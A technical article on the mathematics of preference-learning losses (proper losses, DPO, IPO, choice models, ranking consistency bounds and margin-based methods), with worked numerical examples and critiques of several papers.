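Suppose annotators prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\eta$, and a model predicts $q$. A loss on predicted probabilities has two parts, $\ell_1(q)$ for comparisons that $y$ won and $\ell_0(q)$ for those it lost. Its expected value is $\eta\,\ell_1(q) + (1-\eta)\,\ell_0(q)$. The loss is proper if $q=\eta$ minimises this value for every $\eta$, and strictly proper if no other prediction does equally well. The log-loss, with parts $-\log q$ and $-\log(1-q)$, is strictly proper, and so is squared error, with parts $(1-q)^2$ and $q^2$. Absolute error, with parts $1-q$ and $q$, is not proper. At $\eta = 0.8$ its expected value is $0.8 - 0.6q$, which is smallest at $q = 1$ instead of $q = 0.8$.

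The statistician Leonard Savage set out much of this theory in 1971. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, develop it for data with two possible labels. A differentiable loss is proper exactly when

$$\frac{-\ell_1'(q)}{1-q} = \frac{\ell_0'(q)}{q} = w(q)$$

for some non-negative weight function $w$. The slope of the expected loss is then $(q-\eta)\,w(q)$, which is negative when the prediction is too low and positive when it is too high. The weight is 2 for squared error and $1/(q(1-q))$ for the log-loss, so the log-loss penalises errors near 0 and 1 much more heavily.

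For any proper loss, the expected loss from predicting $q$ minus the expected loss from predicting the true probability $\eta$ is a Bregman divergence, which is the height at $\eta$ of some convex curve above its tangent at $q$. For squared error, this divergence is $(\eta-q)^2$. For the log-loss, the curve is the negative entropy, and the divergence is the KL divergence from $\eta$ to $q$.

Reward models output scores, so we also need a link, an increasing function that maps a probability to a score difference. Each strictly proper loss has a canonical link, $\ell_0(q)-\ell_1(q)$. For the log-loss, this is the log-odds, $\log q - \log(1-q)$. Its inverse is the logistic (sigmoid) function $\sigma$, and substituting $q=\sigma(t)$ into $-\log q$ gives the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-t})$.

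*DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the KL penalty in the RLHF objective belongs to the same family. It is the Bregman divergence of the log-loss for a choice among many responses. The convex function behind it is $\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y)$, whose slope with respect to $\pi(y)$ is $\log\pi(y)$ plus a constant. This slope gives the log-probability ratio in DPO's derivation. DPO therefore uses the log-loss both to penalise distance from the reference and to fit the labels, and a developer can change either use while keeping the other.

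### One pair under five losses

Many preference methods apply a standard classification loss $f$ to the difference $t$ between the winner's score and the loser's. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that the logistic loss gives DPO, the squared loss gives IPO, and the hinge loss gives the main part of SLiC. In all three methods, the score is $\beta$ times the log-probability ratio, up to a constant factor.

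Suppose annotators prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability 0.8 and the model can choose any $t$ for this pair. The expected loss is $0.8f(t) + 0.2f(-t)$. For the exponential loss, setting the slope to zero gives $0.8e^{-t} = 0.2e^{t}$, so $e^{2t} = 4$ and $t = 0.693$. The other values follow the same way.

| Loss | $f(t)$ | Best $t$, $\eta=0.8$ | Best $t$, $\eta=0.99$ | Best $t$, $\eta=1$ | How to recover $\eta$ |
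|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-t})$ | 1.386 | 4.595 | Infinite | $\sigma(t)$ |
| Exponential | $e^{-t}$ | 0.693 | 2.298 | Infinite | $\sigma(2t)$ |
| Squared | $(t-1)^2$ | 0.6 | 0.98 | 1 | $(1+t)/2$ |
| Hinge | $\max(0,\,1-t)$ | 1 | 1 | Anything from 1 up | Impossible |
| Savage | $1/(1+e^{t})^2$ | 1.386 | 4.595 | Infinite | $\sigma(t)$ |

Minimising the hinge loss does not recover the preference probability $\eta$. When $\eta = 0.8$, for example, the expected loss at difference $t$ is $1-0.6t$ between −1 and 1, and it rises beyond 1. The best difference is 1 for every $\eta$ strictly between 0.5 and 1, so it shows which response annotators prefer but not how often.

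With more than one pair, scores can reproduce all the probabilities only if those probabilities meet a condition that depends on the loss. For the logistic, exponential and Savage losses, the log-odds must add along a chain, which is the Bradley–Terry model. For the squared loss, $2\eta-1$ must add instead. In the running example, A beats B with probability 0.6, B beats C with probability 0.7, and A beats C with probability 0.778. Adding $2\eta-1$ for the first two pairs gives $0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6$, which would require A to beat C with probability 0.8. If the three pairs are equally common, the best squared-loss scores predict 0.593, 0.693 and 0.785, slightly wrong on every pair, while the logistic loss fits all three exactly.

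The squared loss has a compensating advantage, which is that the scores that minimise it are easy to interpret whatever the preferences are. Tang and colleagues note that if both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same source, a response's score is its average probability of beating a response from that source, up to an additive constant and, here, a factor of 2. This average is the Borda count, weighted by how often the source produces each opponent.

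### Certain preferences and the KL penalty

The logistic loss is the one in the table in common use, and the score difference $t$ that minimises it is infinite when $\eta = 1$. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes the KL penalty ineffective. In DPO, $t$ equals $\beta$ times the difference in log-probability ratios. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its reference when $t$ is finite, but when $t$ is infinite the optimal policy never produces the losing response, however large $\beta$ is.

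Small samples of comparisons are often unanimous, even though few true preferences are. If $\eta$ is 0.8, three independent comparisons all favour the same response with probability 0.52. If a dataset contains only one comparison of each pair, the observed frequency is always 0 or 1.

To locate the cause, Azar and colleagues write a general objective, ΨPO, directly in terms of preference probabilities. With $\mu$ as the source of the opponents, it is

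$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi(\eta(y,y'))\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. Suppose $\Psi$ is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds. The average of $\Psi$ over opponents is then $s(y)$ minus the average score of the opponents, which is the same for every $y$, so the objective has the same optimum as RLHF and DPO. The log-odds give a large reward for improving preferences that are already nearly certain. Raising a win probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.4.

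Identity preference optimisation (IPO) sets $\Psi(q)=q$ instead, so the policy maximises its average win probability minus the KL penalty. The solution is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{p(y)/\beta}$, where $p(y)$ is the average probability that $y$ beats a response from $\mu$. Since $p(y)$ lies between 0 and 1, training can change the ratio of two responses' probabilities by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$.

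Azar and colleagues derive a loss that reaches this solution from stored comparisons, without a reward model:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

This is the squared loss in the table, with $t$ equal to $2\beta$ times the difference in log-ratios. At $\eta = 0.8$, the target for this difference is $1/(2\beta)$ in four fifths of the records and $-1/(2\beta)$ in the rest, so the loss is minimised at their mean, $0.3/\beta$. The derivation assumes that both responses are drawn independently from $\mu$, and that $\mu$ can produce the same responses as the reference policy.

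For two responses that are equally likely under both $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\mu$, the optimal policies produce the preferred response this often:

| $\beta$ | DPO, $\eta=0.8$ | DPO, $\eta=1$ | IPO, $\eta=0.8$ | IPO, $\eta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | 100% | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 80% | 100% | 57.4% | 62.2% |
| 10 | 53.5% | 100% | 50.7% | 51.2% |

The rows show that $\beta$ has no effect on DPO when $\eta=1$. They do not show that IPO is more cautious in general, because the same $\beta$ has a different effect in each method.

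Azar and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with three responses, comparing each pair once. One response won both of its comparisons. DPO converged to always producing that response for every value of $\beta$ they tried. IPO stayed near the reference when the penalty was strong.

Another of their simulations, with four responses, is harder to interpret. Response A beats one rival 99 per cent of the time but loses to the other two 75 per cent of the time, while response B beats every rival 75 per cent of the time. They report that, with $\beta = 0.1$, DPO chose A and IPO chose B. Yet if all pairs are equally common, the best logistic fit also ranks B first, because fitted Bradley–Terry scores have the same order as average win rates. The reported difference would then have to come from sampling or training rather than from the minima of the losses.

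IPO's treatment of near-certain preferences also has a drawback. If losing a comparison means that a response was dangerous, raising the probability of winning from 0.99 to 0.999 removes nine tenths of the failures, but IPO's objective improves by only 0.009.

### Other ways to keep scores finite

An infinite optimum matters only if training gets close to it, and several features of ordinary training prevent this. Developers usually make only a few passes over the dataset. Under the logistic loss, the gradient for a pair shrinks as its score difference grows. A single score difference that can vary freely, starting at zero and trained by gradient descent with a step size of 1, reaches about 4.6 after 100 steps and about 9.2 after 10,000. A network also computes all its scores from shared parameters, so conflicting labels on similar pairs limit how large the scores grow.

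Azar and colleagues accept part of this reply. They mention early stopping as a remedy and suggest that RLHF suffers less than DPO in practice because its reward model underfits, which keeps the rewards finite. The advantage cannot come from a different optimum, because they prove that if the logistic loss has a minimum at finite scores, RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy whether or not the Bradley–Terry model holds. Tang and colleagues extend the equivalence to other losses, as long as the reward model and the policy use the same loss.

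Smoothed labels limit the scores directly. If a developer trains on a target of 0.9 for each winner instead of 1, the best score difference for a unanimous pair is $\log 9$, or 2.197, and $\beta$ has an effect again. Smoothing also biases the other scores. At $\eta=0.8$ the average target is $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1 = 0.74$, so the best difference falls from 1.386 to 1.046. A developer who knows the amount of smoothing can undo this bias afterwards.

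These remedies weaken the case for replacing the logistic loss, though early stopping makes the policy's distance from the reference depend on the length of training as well as on $\beta$. Experiments by Tang and colleagues also weaken that case. In a controlled simulation and a summarisation task, policies trained with different losses achieved similar trade-offs between performance and distance from the reference once each loss used its own best value of $\beta$. Much of the apparent difference between losses may therefore come from the strength of the penalty.

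### Separating the loss from the choice model

DPO's derivation uses the Bradley–Terry model, and many later methods keep that model to justify their losses. Zhou and colleagues argue that these methods don't need it. In their framework, a developer separately chooses a penalty for deviating from the reference policy, a model of human choice, and a loss for fitting the labels.

Zhou and colleagues argue that the penalty must come from a proper loss, because a developer may train in several rounds, and a policy that has just finished one round should be the best possible reference for itself in the next. Any Bregman divergence that comes from a proper loss meets this requirement. The KL divergence, which comes from the log-loss, is special because with three or more responses the log-loss is the only proper loss in which the loss for each response depends only on that response's probability.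 Zhou and colleagues also construct alternatives in which the difference between two responses' scores depends only on those responses' probabilities, so the normalising constant still cancels, as it does in DPO.

For the choice model they adapt a 1974 theory from mathematical psychology by Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne. It lets annotators abstain, for example by choosing $y$ 60 per cent of the time, $y'$ 20 per cent, and neither 20 per cent. The theory needs assumptions about lotteries, in which chance decides which of two responses the annotator sees:

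- The probability of choosing a lottery is the weighted average of the probabilities of choosing the responses in it.
- Nobody abstains between two copies of the same option.
- If annotators compare one option with two others without abstaining, and it beats both or loses to both, they can also compare those two.
- If annotators prefer one option to another, a chain of options connects the two, with a preference and no abstention at each step.
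- Strengths of preference combine consistently. If A beats B at least as strongly as D beats E, and B beats C at least as strongly as E beats F, then A beats C at least as strongly as D beats F.

Zhou and colleagues prove that under these assumptions there are utilities $u$ and a strictly increasing function $F$ such that annotators choose $y$ over $y'$ with probability $F(u(y)-u(y'))$. The function satisfies $F(z)+F(-z)\le 1$, and the difference between this sum and 1 is the probability that an annotator abstains. The Bradley–Terry model is the case $F=\sigma$, in which the sum is always 1 and annotators never abstain.

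However, the assumptions, taken literally, seem to rule out abstention. Two copies of a lottery that shows $y$ or $y'$ with equal probability will show the same response half the time, and half the time one will show $y$ and the other $y'$. If annotators never abstain between the copies, they can't abstain between $y$ and $y'$ either. Restricting the no-abstention rule to copies of a single response would avoid the problem, but the proof would need checking again.

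The theory also has limits, because it relaxes only the assumption about the shape of the curve that converts utility differences into probabilities. Every response still has a single utility. If A beats B 60 per cent of the time and B beats C 70 per cent of the time, then A has a larger advantage over C than B does, so A must beat C more than 70 per cent of the time. The earlier example of ordered preferences, in which A beats C only 65 per cent of the time, is therefore inconsistent with both this theory and the Bradley–Terry model, as are majority cycles.

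Zhou and colleagues' main theorem covers any strictly increasing function $\psi$, used as the training loss in the form $\psi(-t)$, and any choice curve $F$ that the theory allows. For each such pair, they construct a strictly proper loss with two parts, one of which gives $\psi$ when applied to a probability from the choice model. They conclude that a developer can choose a loss without committing to any particular account of human choice.

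Training won't necessarily recover the true probabilities under every combination. Preference records list the winner first, so training applies the same function $\psi$ to every record and never uses the other part of the constructed loss. The predicted probabilities are guaranteed to be right only if the two parts satisfy $\ell_0(q) = \ell_1(1-q)$. Reid and Williamson show that a proper loss with this symmetry is determined by half of one part, which leaves little freedom in choosing the loss.

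For example, suppose a developer combines the logistic loss with Thurstone's Gaussian curve. At $\eta = 0.8$ the logistic loss still leads to a score difference of 1.386, because the choice curve does not affect the training loss. The Gaussian curve converts 1.386 into a probability of 0.917. To get 0.8, the developer would have to train with both parts of the constructed loss, which would no longer be the logistic loss. The theorem thus shows that every such loss is formally compatible with every such choice model, but a developer who wants accurate probabilities still has to match them.

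### Losses that are not convex

Zhou and colleagues' theorem requires $\psi$ to be increasing but does not require it to be convex, which they present as an unexpected freedom. The requirement that $\psi$ be increasing excludes IPO's squared loss, which rises again when $t$ exceeds 1.

Proper losses did not have to be convex in the older theory either. *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation* (2024) restates Reid and Williamson's condition: with weight function $w$ and link $\Lambda$, both parts of the loss are convex in the score exactly when

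$$-\frac1q \;\le\; \frac{w'(q)}{w(q)} - \frac{\Lambda''(q)}{\Lambda'(q)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-q}$$

for every $q$ between 0 and 1. Squared error satisfies this with a linear link. With the log-odds as its link it becomes the Savage loss in the table, and the condition holds only for $q$ between 1/3 and 2/3. The Savage loss is therefore strictly proper but not convex.

One reason to use a bounded loss is that annotators make mistakes. A record that contradicts a confident prediction can add any amount to the logistic loss, but at most 1 to the Savage loss. Reid and Williamson show that no convex proper loss is robust to random labelling errors. The disadvantage is that training with a bounded loss barely corrects the model's confident mistakes. At $t=-5$ the slope of the logistic loss is −0.99, while that of the Savage loss is about −0.01.

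Zhou and colleagues tried a different non-convex loss in what they call a toy experiment. It follows the exponential loss until the loss reaches $a/2$, then levels off at $a$. They used it to train Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, for 200 steps of eight comparisons each, and another language model judged its answers against those of a model trained with the exponential loss. Averaged over two runs, its answers won 53.0 per cent of the time with $a=3$, 54.5 per cent with $a=6$ and 44.6 per cent with $a=10$. They did not test DPO's logistic loss, and they say the experiment isn't meant to support firm conclusions.

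This loss also shows the limit of their theorem. While the odds of a preference are below $a^2/4$, the best score difference is the same as for the exponential loss. Above that point it is infinite, because the loss on the contradicting records has levelled off. With $a=3$, the best difference is infinite for every preference probability above about 0.69, including 0.8. The loss then has the problem that Azar and colleagues found in DPO, even when preferences are well short of certain.

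### When two objectives are the same

The exponential and logistic losses can lead to the same optimal policy. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, the scores that minimise the exponential loss are exactly half those that minimise the logistic loss, so a policy trained with the exponential loss and $\beta/2$ has the same optimum as DPO with $\beta$. When the model fails, the two losses weight the unavoidable errors differently, and in general no choice of $\beta$ makes their optimal policies agree.

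Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, proposes a general procedure that breaks each objective into three kinds of operation on the score difference: adding a term for each response, multiplying by a weight, and applying a monotone function. An objective has a standard form if the added terms are differences between scores, the weights depend only on the prompt, and the function is strictly monotone. Gaikwad reduces 25 of 33 methods to 14 standard forms, and ten of the 25 share DPO's form.

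The procedure also gives counterexamples, such as GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method used to train the model DeepSeek-R1. GRPO subtracts the batch's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the batch's standard deviation. If a batch contains only two responses, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6, their rescaled rewards differ by 2. Adding responses with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2 reduces the difference to about 0.9. In Gaikwad's standard form, the difference depends only on the prompt and the two responses, so GRPO's objective cannot be written in that form.

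The claims of equivalence are less reliable. Gaikwad defines two objectives as equivalent if they lead to the same ordering of responses, but the proof assumes that the same ordering implies the same scores. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 give three responses the same order as scores of 0, 1 and 5, but they imply different preference probabilities and different policies. The group of ten includes cDPO, which is DPO with smoothed labels, but when all comparisons of a pair favour the same response, smoothing makes the best score difference finite instead of infinite. The group also includes Nash-MD, an algorithm for Nash learning. Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning and RLHF have different worst-case guarantees, so they cannot always produce the same policy.

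## Whether a low loss guarantees correct rankings

Developers minimise a smooth loss, but they usually want a model that picks the response people prefer. In 2006, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe worked out when minimising such a loss also minimises classification error, and their analysis also applies to a single pair of responses. Suppose annotators prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\eta$, and the model can choose any score difference $t$. The expected loss is $\eta f(t) + (1-\eta) f(-t)$. The loss $f$ is classification-calibrated if, whenever $\eta \ne 1/2$, approaching the minimum of this expression forces $t$ to take the sign of $2\eta-1$, so the model favours the response that annotators prefer more often.

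A convex loss $f$ is classification-calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero and $f'(0)$ is negative. The slope of the expected loss at $t=0$ is $(2\eta-1)f'(0)$, so if $f'(0)$ is negative, the expected loss falls as $t$ moves from zero towards the preferred response, and convexity puts the minimum on that side. The logistic, exponential, squared and hinge losses all meet this condition. The perceptron loss, $\max(0,-t)$, does not, because it has a kink at zero. Its expected value is lowest at $t=0$ whenever $\eta$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, so a model that gives every response the same score minimises it.

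### From one pair to overall accuracy

No trained model reaches the exact minimum loss, so a useful guarantee has to cover models that come close. Wills and colleagues extend the classical guarantee to comparisons. They measure success by contextual preference accuracy, the probability that a model's choice in a random comparison agrees with the annotator's label, with half credit when the model's scores are tied. The highest possible accuracy is the average, over comparisons, of the larger of $\eta$ and $1-\eta$. If annotators split 70 to 30 on every pair, this maximum is 70 per cent.

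Their theorem bounds the shortfall from this optimum:

$$\text{shortfall in accuracy} \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\text{excess logistic risk}},$$

where the excess is over the lowest loss that any function of a prompt and two responses could achieve. The proof takes one pair at a time. Let $q$ be the model's predicted probability that annotators prefer $y$.

- If the model picks the response that annotators prefer more often, the shortfall on the pair is zero.
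- If it picks the other response, the shortfall is $|2\eta-1|$. Since $q$ and $\eta$ are then on opposite sides of one half, this is at most $2|\eta-q|$. A tie also satisfies this limit.
- Pinsker's inequality, a standard result relating differences in probability to KL divergence, gives $|\eta-q| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\eta\,\|\,q)/2}$. This KL divergence is the pair's excess logistic loss, so the shortfall on the pair is at most $\sqrt2$ times the square root of its excess.
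- Averaging over pairs preserves the inequality, because the average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average.

An excess of 0.01 therefore allows a shortfall of up to 0.14. For example, if annotators prefer one response 57 per cent of the time on every pair, and the model gives that response a probability just under 50 per cent, the excess is 0.0098 and the shortfall is 0.14. In general, the constant $\sqrt2$ cannot be made smaller.

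Because of the square root, reducing the guaranteed shortfall tenfold requires reducing the excess a hundredfold. Other smooth losses have the same weakness, as Zhong (2025) proves for binary classification in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*. The hinge loss, which is not smooth, gives a stronger guarantee. When $\eta$ is above one half, its lowest expected value is $2(1-\eta)$, and any score difference on the wrong side has an expected loss of at least 1. The excess is therefore at least $2\eta-1$, which equals the shortfall, so an excess hinge loss of 0.01 limits the shortfall to 0.01. However, preference probabilities cannot be recovered from hinge-loss scores.

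### What the accuracy means for a trained policy

A DPO policy scores a response by the log of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy. It therefore ranks higher the response whose probability training has increased by the larger factor, or reduced by the smaller one. In the example about tides, the DPO optimum with $\beta=1$ has the highest possible accuracy on the pair but still produces the worse explanation 92 per cent of the time.

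Accuracy on the compared pairs doesn't even ensure an improvement over the reference policy. A theorem in Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, shows what would. Suppose responses have true rewards $r$, and let $w(y)$ be the factor by which training has changed the probability of $y$. The change in average reward is the covariance of $r$ and $w$ under the reference policy. It equals half the average of

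$$\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\big(w(y)-w(y')\big)$$

over two independent draws from the reference. If training has favoured the better response in *every* pair, no such product is negative, and the average reward rises unless all responses are equally good.

The condition covers pairs that nobody compared. In the running example, if the Bradley–Terry scores are the true rewards, the reference policy's average reward is 0.50. The RLHF optimum favours the better response in all three pairs and raises the average to 0.77. The policy that gives A and B probabilities of 0.1 each and C a probability of 0.8 does equally well on comparisons of A with B, but it favours C over both, and its average reward is 0.21.

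### Pairs that are easy separately can be hard together

The theorem of Wills and colleagues compares a model with functions that can treat each pair of responses separately. A reward model must give each response a single score, and under this constraint the scores with the lowest logistic loss may not be the ones that rank pairs most accurately.

In Xing's example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 order all three pairs correctly and give an accuracy of about 69 per cent. The best logistic fit puts B above A and has an accuracy of about 63 per cent. The $\sqrt2$ bound still holds. The fit's loss is 0.042 nats above the minimum over all functions, so the bound allows a shortfall in accuracy of 0.29, far more than the actual 0.07.

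In the cycle with probabilities of 0.7, the best orderings agree with two of the three majorities and have an accuracy of 57 per cent. Minimising a convex loss cannot guarantee one of these orderings. If some scores minimise the loss, then by symmetry so do the same scores moved one or two places round the cycle, and by convexity so does the average of all three versions. That average gives every response the same score, so its accuracy is 50 per cent.

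Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2010), in *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms*, found that many common ranking losses fail to lead to the best ordering even when the labels contain little noise. Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari (2012), in *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking*, proved that no convex loss on scores can lead to the best ordering for every set of pairwise preferences. One reason to expect this is that convex losses are usually easy to minimise, whereas finding the ordering that agrees with the most pairwise judgements is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

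Ordering most pairs correctly may also be the wrong goal. In *Beyond Surrogates*, Pu, Lian and Chen (2026) classify evaluation measures by whether they judge single items, pairs or whole lists. They find that near-optimal performance on pairs gives only a weak guarantee about the whole list, while the reverse guarantee is strong. Suppose one item in a list of 1,000 is relevant and a model puts it tenth. The model orders 99.1 per cent of the relevant–irrelevant pairs correctly, but its reciprocal rank (1 divided by the position of the first relevant item) is only 0.1. Someone who uses a reward model to pick the best of many responses cares mostly about the top of the list.

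### When a model can barely separate two responses

Since real models come from a restricted family, one might prefer to compare a model with the best member of its own family. Such guarantees are called $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bounds, where $\mathcal{H}$ is the family. They have the form

$$\text{error} - \text{best error in } \mathcal{H} \;\le\; \Gamma\big(\text{loss} - \text{best loss in } \mathcal{H}\big)$$

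for some increasing function $\Gamma$, with correction terms on both sides that vanish when the data contain only one pair. The family can matter a great deal in practice. Zhong cites experiments in which a loss with a guarantee for its own family, but none over all functions, outperformed a loss with the classical guarantee.

Mohri and Zhong prove that for some families every bound of this kind is useless, because $\Gamma$ must be at least 1 everywhere, and no error rate exceeds 1. The family must meet three conditions:

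- it can rank any given pair in either order;
- it includes the function that scores everything as zero;
- for every $\varepsilon>0$, there are two responses to some prompt that no function in the family separates by as much as $\varepsilon$.

They call the third condition equicontinuity, although it is weaker than the standard definition. They argue that neural networks satisfy it because a continuous function gives nearly the same score to near-synonyms.

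One such pair is enough for the proof. Let $\varepsilon=0.01$, and suppose annotators always prefer the second response. The zero function has a logistic loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693. The best function in the family scores the second response almost 0.01 higher than the first, which lowers the loss to about 0.688. The zero function's excess loss is thus at most 0.005, and choosing more similar responses makes it arbitrarily small. Mohri and Zhong count a tie as a choice of the first response, so the zero function is always wrong, while the best function is always right. The zero function's excess error therefore stays at 1 even as its excess loss goes to zero.

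If ties received half credit, as in the accuracy measure of Wills and colleagues, the excess error would be 0.5, which is still too large for a useful guarantee. The full result returns if the family contains a function that separates the pair slightly in the wrong direction. Its loss exceeds the best by at most $\varepsilon$, and its ranking is wrong however ties are counted.

The third condition is more doubtful. A network that can rank a pair correctly and multiply its scores by any constant can separate that pair by any amount, which violates the condition. Mohri and Zhong describe language models as having unbounded scores. They prove that, for such models, driving the logistic loss to zero eliminates all ranking errors if there are finitely many pairs, annotators always agree, and the family can rank every pair correctly. This is because a misranked pair has a loss of at least $\log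 2$. The negative theorem is more relevant to networks that cannot scale their scores freely, for example because the developer penalises large weights or trains only a small part of the network.

### Two baselines for the excess loss

The positive and negative theorems measure excess loss from different baselines. In the one-pair case, annotators always agree, so an unrestricted function can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. The zero function's excess loss relative to all functions is therefore $\log 2$, or about 0.693. The bound of Wills and colleagues then allows a shortfall of $\sqrt{2\times0.693}$, or about 1.18, which is more than the largest possible shortfall, so the bound is true but uninformative.

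The two baselines differ by how much the loss of the family's best model exceeds that of the best possible function. In the one-pair case this difference is 0.688, nearly all of the total excess loss. A loss close to that of the family's best model therefore guarantees good rankings only if that model is close to the best possible function. Misfit between scores and preferences, which triangle-curl measures, also increases the difference between the baselines.

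A developer usually can't compute either excess, because the lowest possible loss depends on how often annotators would disagree about each pair. Wills and colleagues bound it theoretically instead. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the excess over all functions is at most the sum of four terms. They account for the limits of the network, the misfit of scores, the network's capacity to fit random labels, and chance variation in $n$ comparisons. If the scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, the last term is

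$$2\log\!\big(1+e^{2B}\big)\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

With $B=5$, $\alpha=0.05$ and 100,000 comparisons, this term alone is 0.086, which allows a shortfall in accuracy of 0.41. Reducing the shortfall that this term allows to 0.1 would take about 30 million comparisons. The theorem identifies the sources of error, but its bound is too loose to certify a typical reward model.

### Requiring a margin

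Mohri and Zhong propose to fix the problem by requiring a margin, a minimum difference $\gamma$ between the scores of the winner and the loser. If every function in the family separated every pair by at least $\gamma$, the excess error would be at most the excess logistic loss divided by $\beta\gamma$, where $\beta$ multiplies the score difference in the loss. But an ordinary network cannot meet this requirement. Its scores vary continuously with the numerical representation of the prompt, so if it scores $y$ higher for one prompt and $y'$ higher for another, the two scores must be equal somewhere between those prompts.

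They therefore put the margin in the loss, which becomes $\log(1+e^{-(t-\gamma)})$ for $\beta=1$. A misranked pair now costs at least $\log(1+e^{\gamma})$. This leads to the bound

$$\text{excess error} \;\le\; \frac{\text{excess margin loss}}{\log(1+e^{\gamma})} + A_\gamma,$$

where both excesses are relative to the best in the family, apart from the same correction terms as before. The extra term $A_\gamma$ is the family's lowest achievable expected margin loss, divided by $\log(1+e^{\gamma})$, minus its lowest achievable error, with both minima taken separately for each pair.

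The term $A_\gamma$ can remove most of the guarantee. In the one-pair case with $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=1$, it is 0.994, so the bound again allows the model to be wrong every time. It is also large when annotators disagree. If they prefer one response 80 per cent of the time, $A_\gamma$ is 0.45 even for a family that can choose any score difference. The ordinary logistic loss has a much better guarantee in this second case, because its minimiser over all functions always ranks the pair correctly. Mohri and Zhong's theorems support the claim that a margin helps when labels are nearly certain and the model can achieve the required separation. This is narrower than their description of a margin as necessary and sufficient for consistency.

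A fixed margin also demands the same separation from near-synonyms as from very different responses. Their method, structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO), scales the margin with semantic distance:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \tau\,\Delta(y_w,y_l)\right).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the distance between the two responses, for instance one minus the cosine similarity of their numerical representations, and $\tau$ sets the scale. For code, Mohri and Zhong suggest the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other. Their theorem for varying margins divides each pair's loss by the penalty for misranking it. The SA-DPO objective leaves out this weighting, so the theorem does not apply to it directly.

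SA-DPO is the same as DPO when the distance between two responses is zero, and it requires a larger score difference at any other distance. It relaxes the margin only in comparison with methods that use a fixed one, such as SimPO, which also drops the reference policy. This makes one of Mohri and Zhong's experiments hard to interpret. They trained Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, on 100 artificial pairs of near-identical responses. DPO ended with a loss of 0.170 and a typical score difference of 1.70, and SA-DPO with a loss of 0.003 and a difference of 6.32. Mohri and Zhong attribute the lower loss to relaxed margins, but SA-DPO separated the near-identical responses much further than DPO did.

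### Steeper losses and the experiments

Mohri and Zhong also compare losses by how steeply they rise for badly misranked pairs. Suppose a family can separate any two responses by at most 1 and the margin is 3. Even if the family can rank every pair correctly, the extra term in the bound is at least 0.70 for the logistic loss, 0.75 for the hinge loss, 0.56 for the squared hinge loss, and 0.42 for the cubic hinge loss, $\max(0,1-t)^3$. On this basis they recommend steeper losses for limited models. The comparison is about how loose the bounds are, since the best model in this example makes no errors under any of the losses. A margin has no effect with the exponential loss, because it multiplies every record's loss by the same constant.

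They tested the ordering on Anthropic's human preference data, training a small number of parameters with a margin of 1. Final accuracy was 71.6 per cent with the logistic loss, 94.5 with IPO's squared loss and 99.7 with the cubic hinge loss. No model could reach 99.7 per cent on new comparisons unless annotators almost never disagreed, so this figure probably shows how closely the model fitted its training data.

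Their main experiments measured accuracy on held-out comparisons, split into two groups at the median semantic distance. They used Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated judgements, and Qwen2.5 7B on a smaller mixed dataset.

| Test comparisons | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, dissimilar responses | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| UltraFeedback, similar responses | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
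| UltraFeedback, most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| Argilla DPO-Mix-7k, dissimilar responses | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Argilla DPO-Mix-7k, similar responses | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

SA-DPO leads in every row, with results averaged over five runs. Its largest gain over DPO is on the most ambiguous comparisons, where one would expect SA-DPO's margins to be small and its loss close to DPO's. This gain may therefore come from what the model learned on other pairs.

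Mohri and Zhong also report that SA-DPO's answers beat DPO's 58.5 per cent of the time in their own test of 200 prompts, scored by an automatic judge called PairRM. Sampling error alone gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 52 to 65 per cent, and a higher score from one automatic judge is weak evidence that people would prefer the answers.

### When some labels are wrong

Steep losses are risky if some labels are wrong. If a model correctly favours a response by a score difference of 3 but the label favours the other response, the loss on that record is 64 with the cubic hinge loss, 3.05 with the logistic loss, and 0.95 with the sigmoid loss, $1/(1+e^{t})$.

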